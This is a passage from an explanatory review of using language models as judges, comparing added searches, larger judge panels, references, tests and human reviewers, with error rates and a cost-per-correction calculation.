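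Search results made a judge less sure on 14% to 29% of the questions. The second threshold helps here by stopping the system from accepting a verdict just because it ran a search. When the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, fewer than half of the top pages overlapped with the originals, but the thresholds still kept error rates within their limits on two datasets.

### Another judge, a reference or a person

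Two of these studies let us compare ways to improve judging on the same items. Zhou and Lin's three small judges accepted 40 of 190 false scientific claims. Replacing them with three much larger judges, of 27 to 72 billion parameters, didn't help. The larger panel accepted 44, and its members were unanimously wrong on 21 claims instead of 10. When the small judges rechecked the claims they had accepted against the published abstracts, only 3 false claims got through. One small judge with a reference also did better than three without. Qwen-2.5-7B alone accepted 10% of the false claims without a reference and 1% to 2% with one. On code, Shu's partial tests did better than both the panel of seven and its best member, though the comparison favoured the tests.

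If the answer can be looked up or executed, a reference or a test is usually a better addition than another judge, but it only catches the errors it covers. On claims that contradicted themselves, giving the judges a reference every time raised the share of false claims accepted from 1.3% to 13.8%. The contradictions weren't in the reference, and comparing each claim with a text seems to have distracted the judges from the claim's internal logic. It is safer to use the reference as a second check that can only reject claims the judges have accepted, which kept the rate at 0.9%.

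Another judge is more useful when no reference exists and a labelled sample shows that it corrects errors the first one makes. To compare it with a person, a developer can use

$$\text{cost per correction} = \frac{\text{price of one check}}{\text{net share of checks that correct a verdict}}$$

At a hypothetical price of one cent per call, each correction would cost about 48 cents with the routed judges on LLMBar and $2.80 with the full panel on MATH-500. A person who takes two minutes per output at $30 an hour and is always right would cost about $2.60 per correction on Shu's close votes, where 38% of the panel's verdicts were wrong, and about $7.40 on the other votes. The tasks differ, so these figures only illustrate the calculation, but they suggest that people aren't always the more expensive option.

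The weakest part is the assumption that the human reviewer is always right. Badshah and colleagues marked the leftover answers for human review but didn't carry out the review. On the pairs that Jung and colleagues' judges declined, an average of 81.5% of human annotators agreed with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the pairs the judges accepted. The outputs that reach a person are likely to be the ones people disagree on most, so one reviewer may not be enough.

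Reviewing close votes finds more errors per hour, but a developer should still have someone review a random sample of the outputs that every judge passed. The sample has to be fairly large because even if a reviewer reads 100 of these outputs and finds nothing wrong, up to 3.6% of all the unanimously passed outputs could still be bad.
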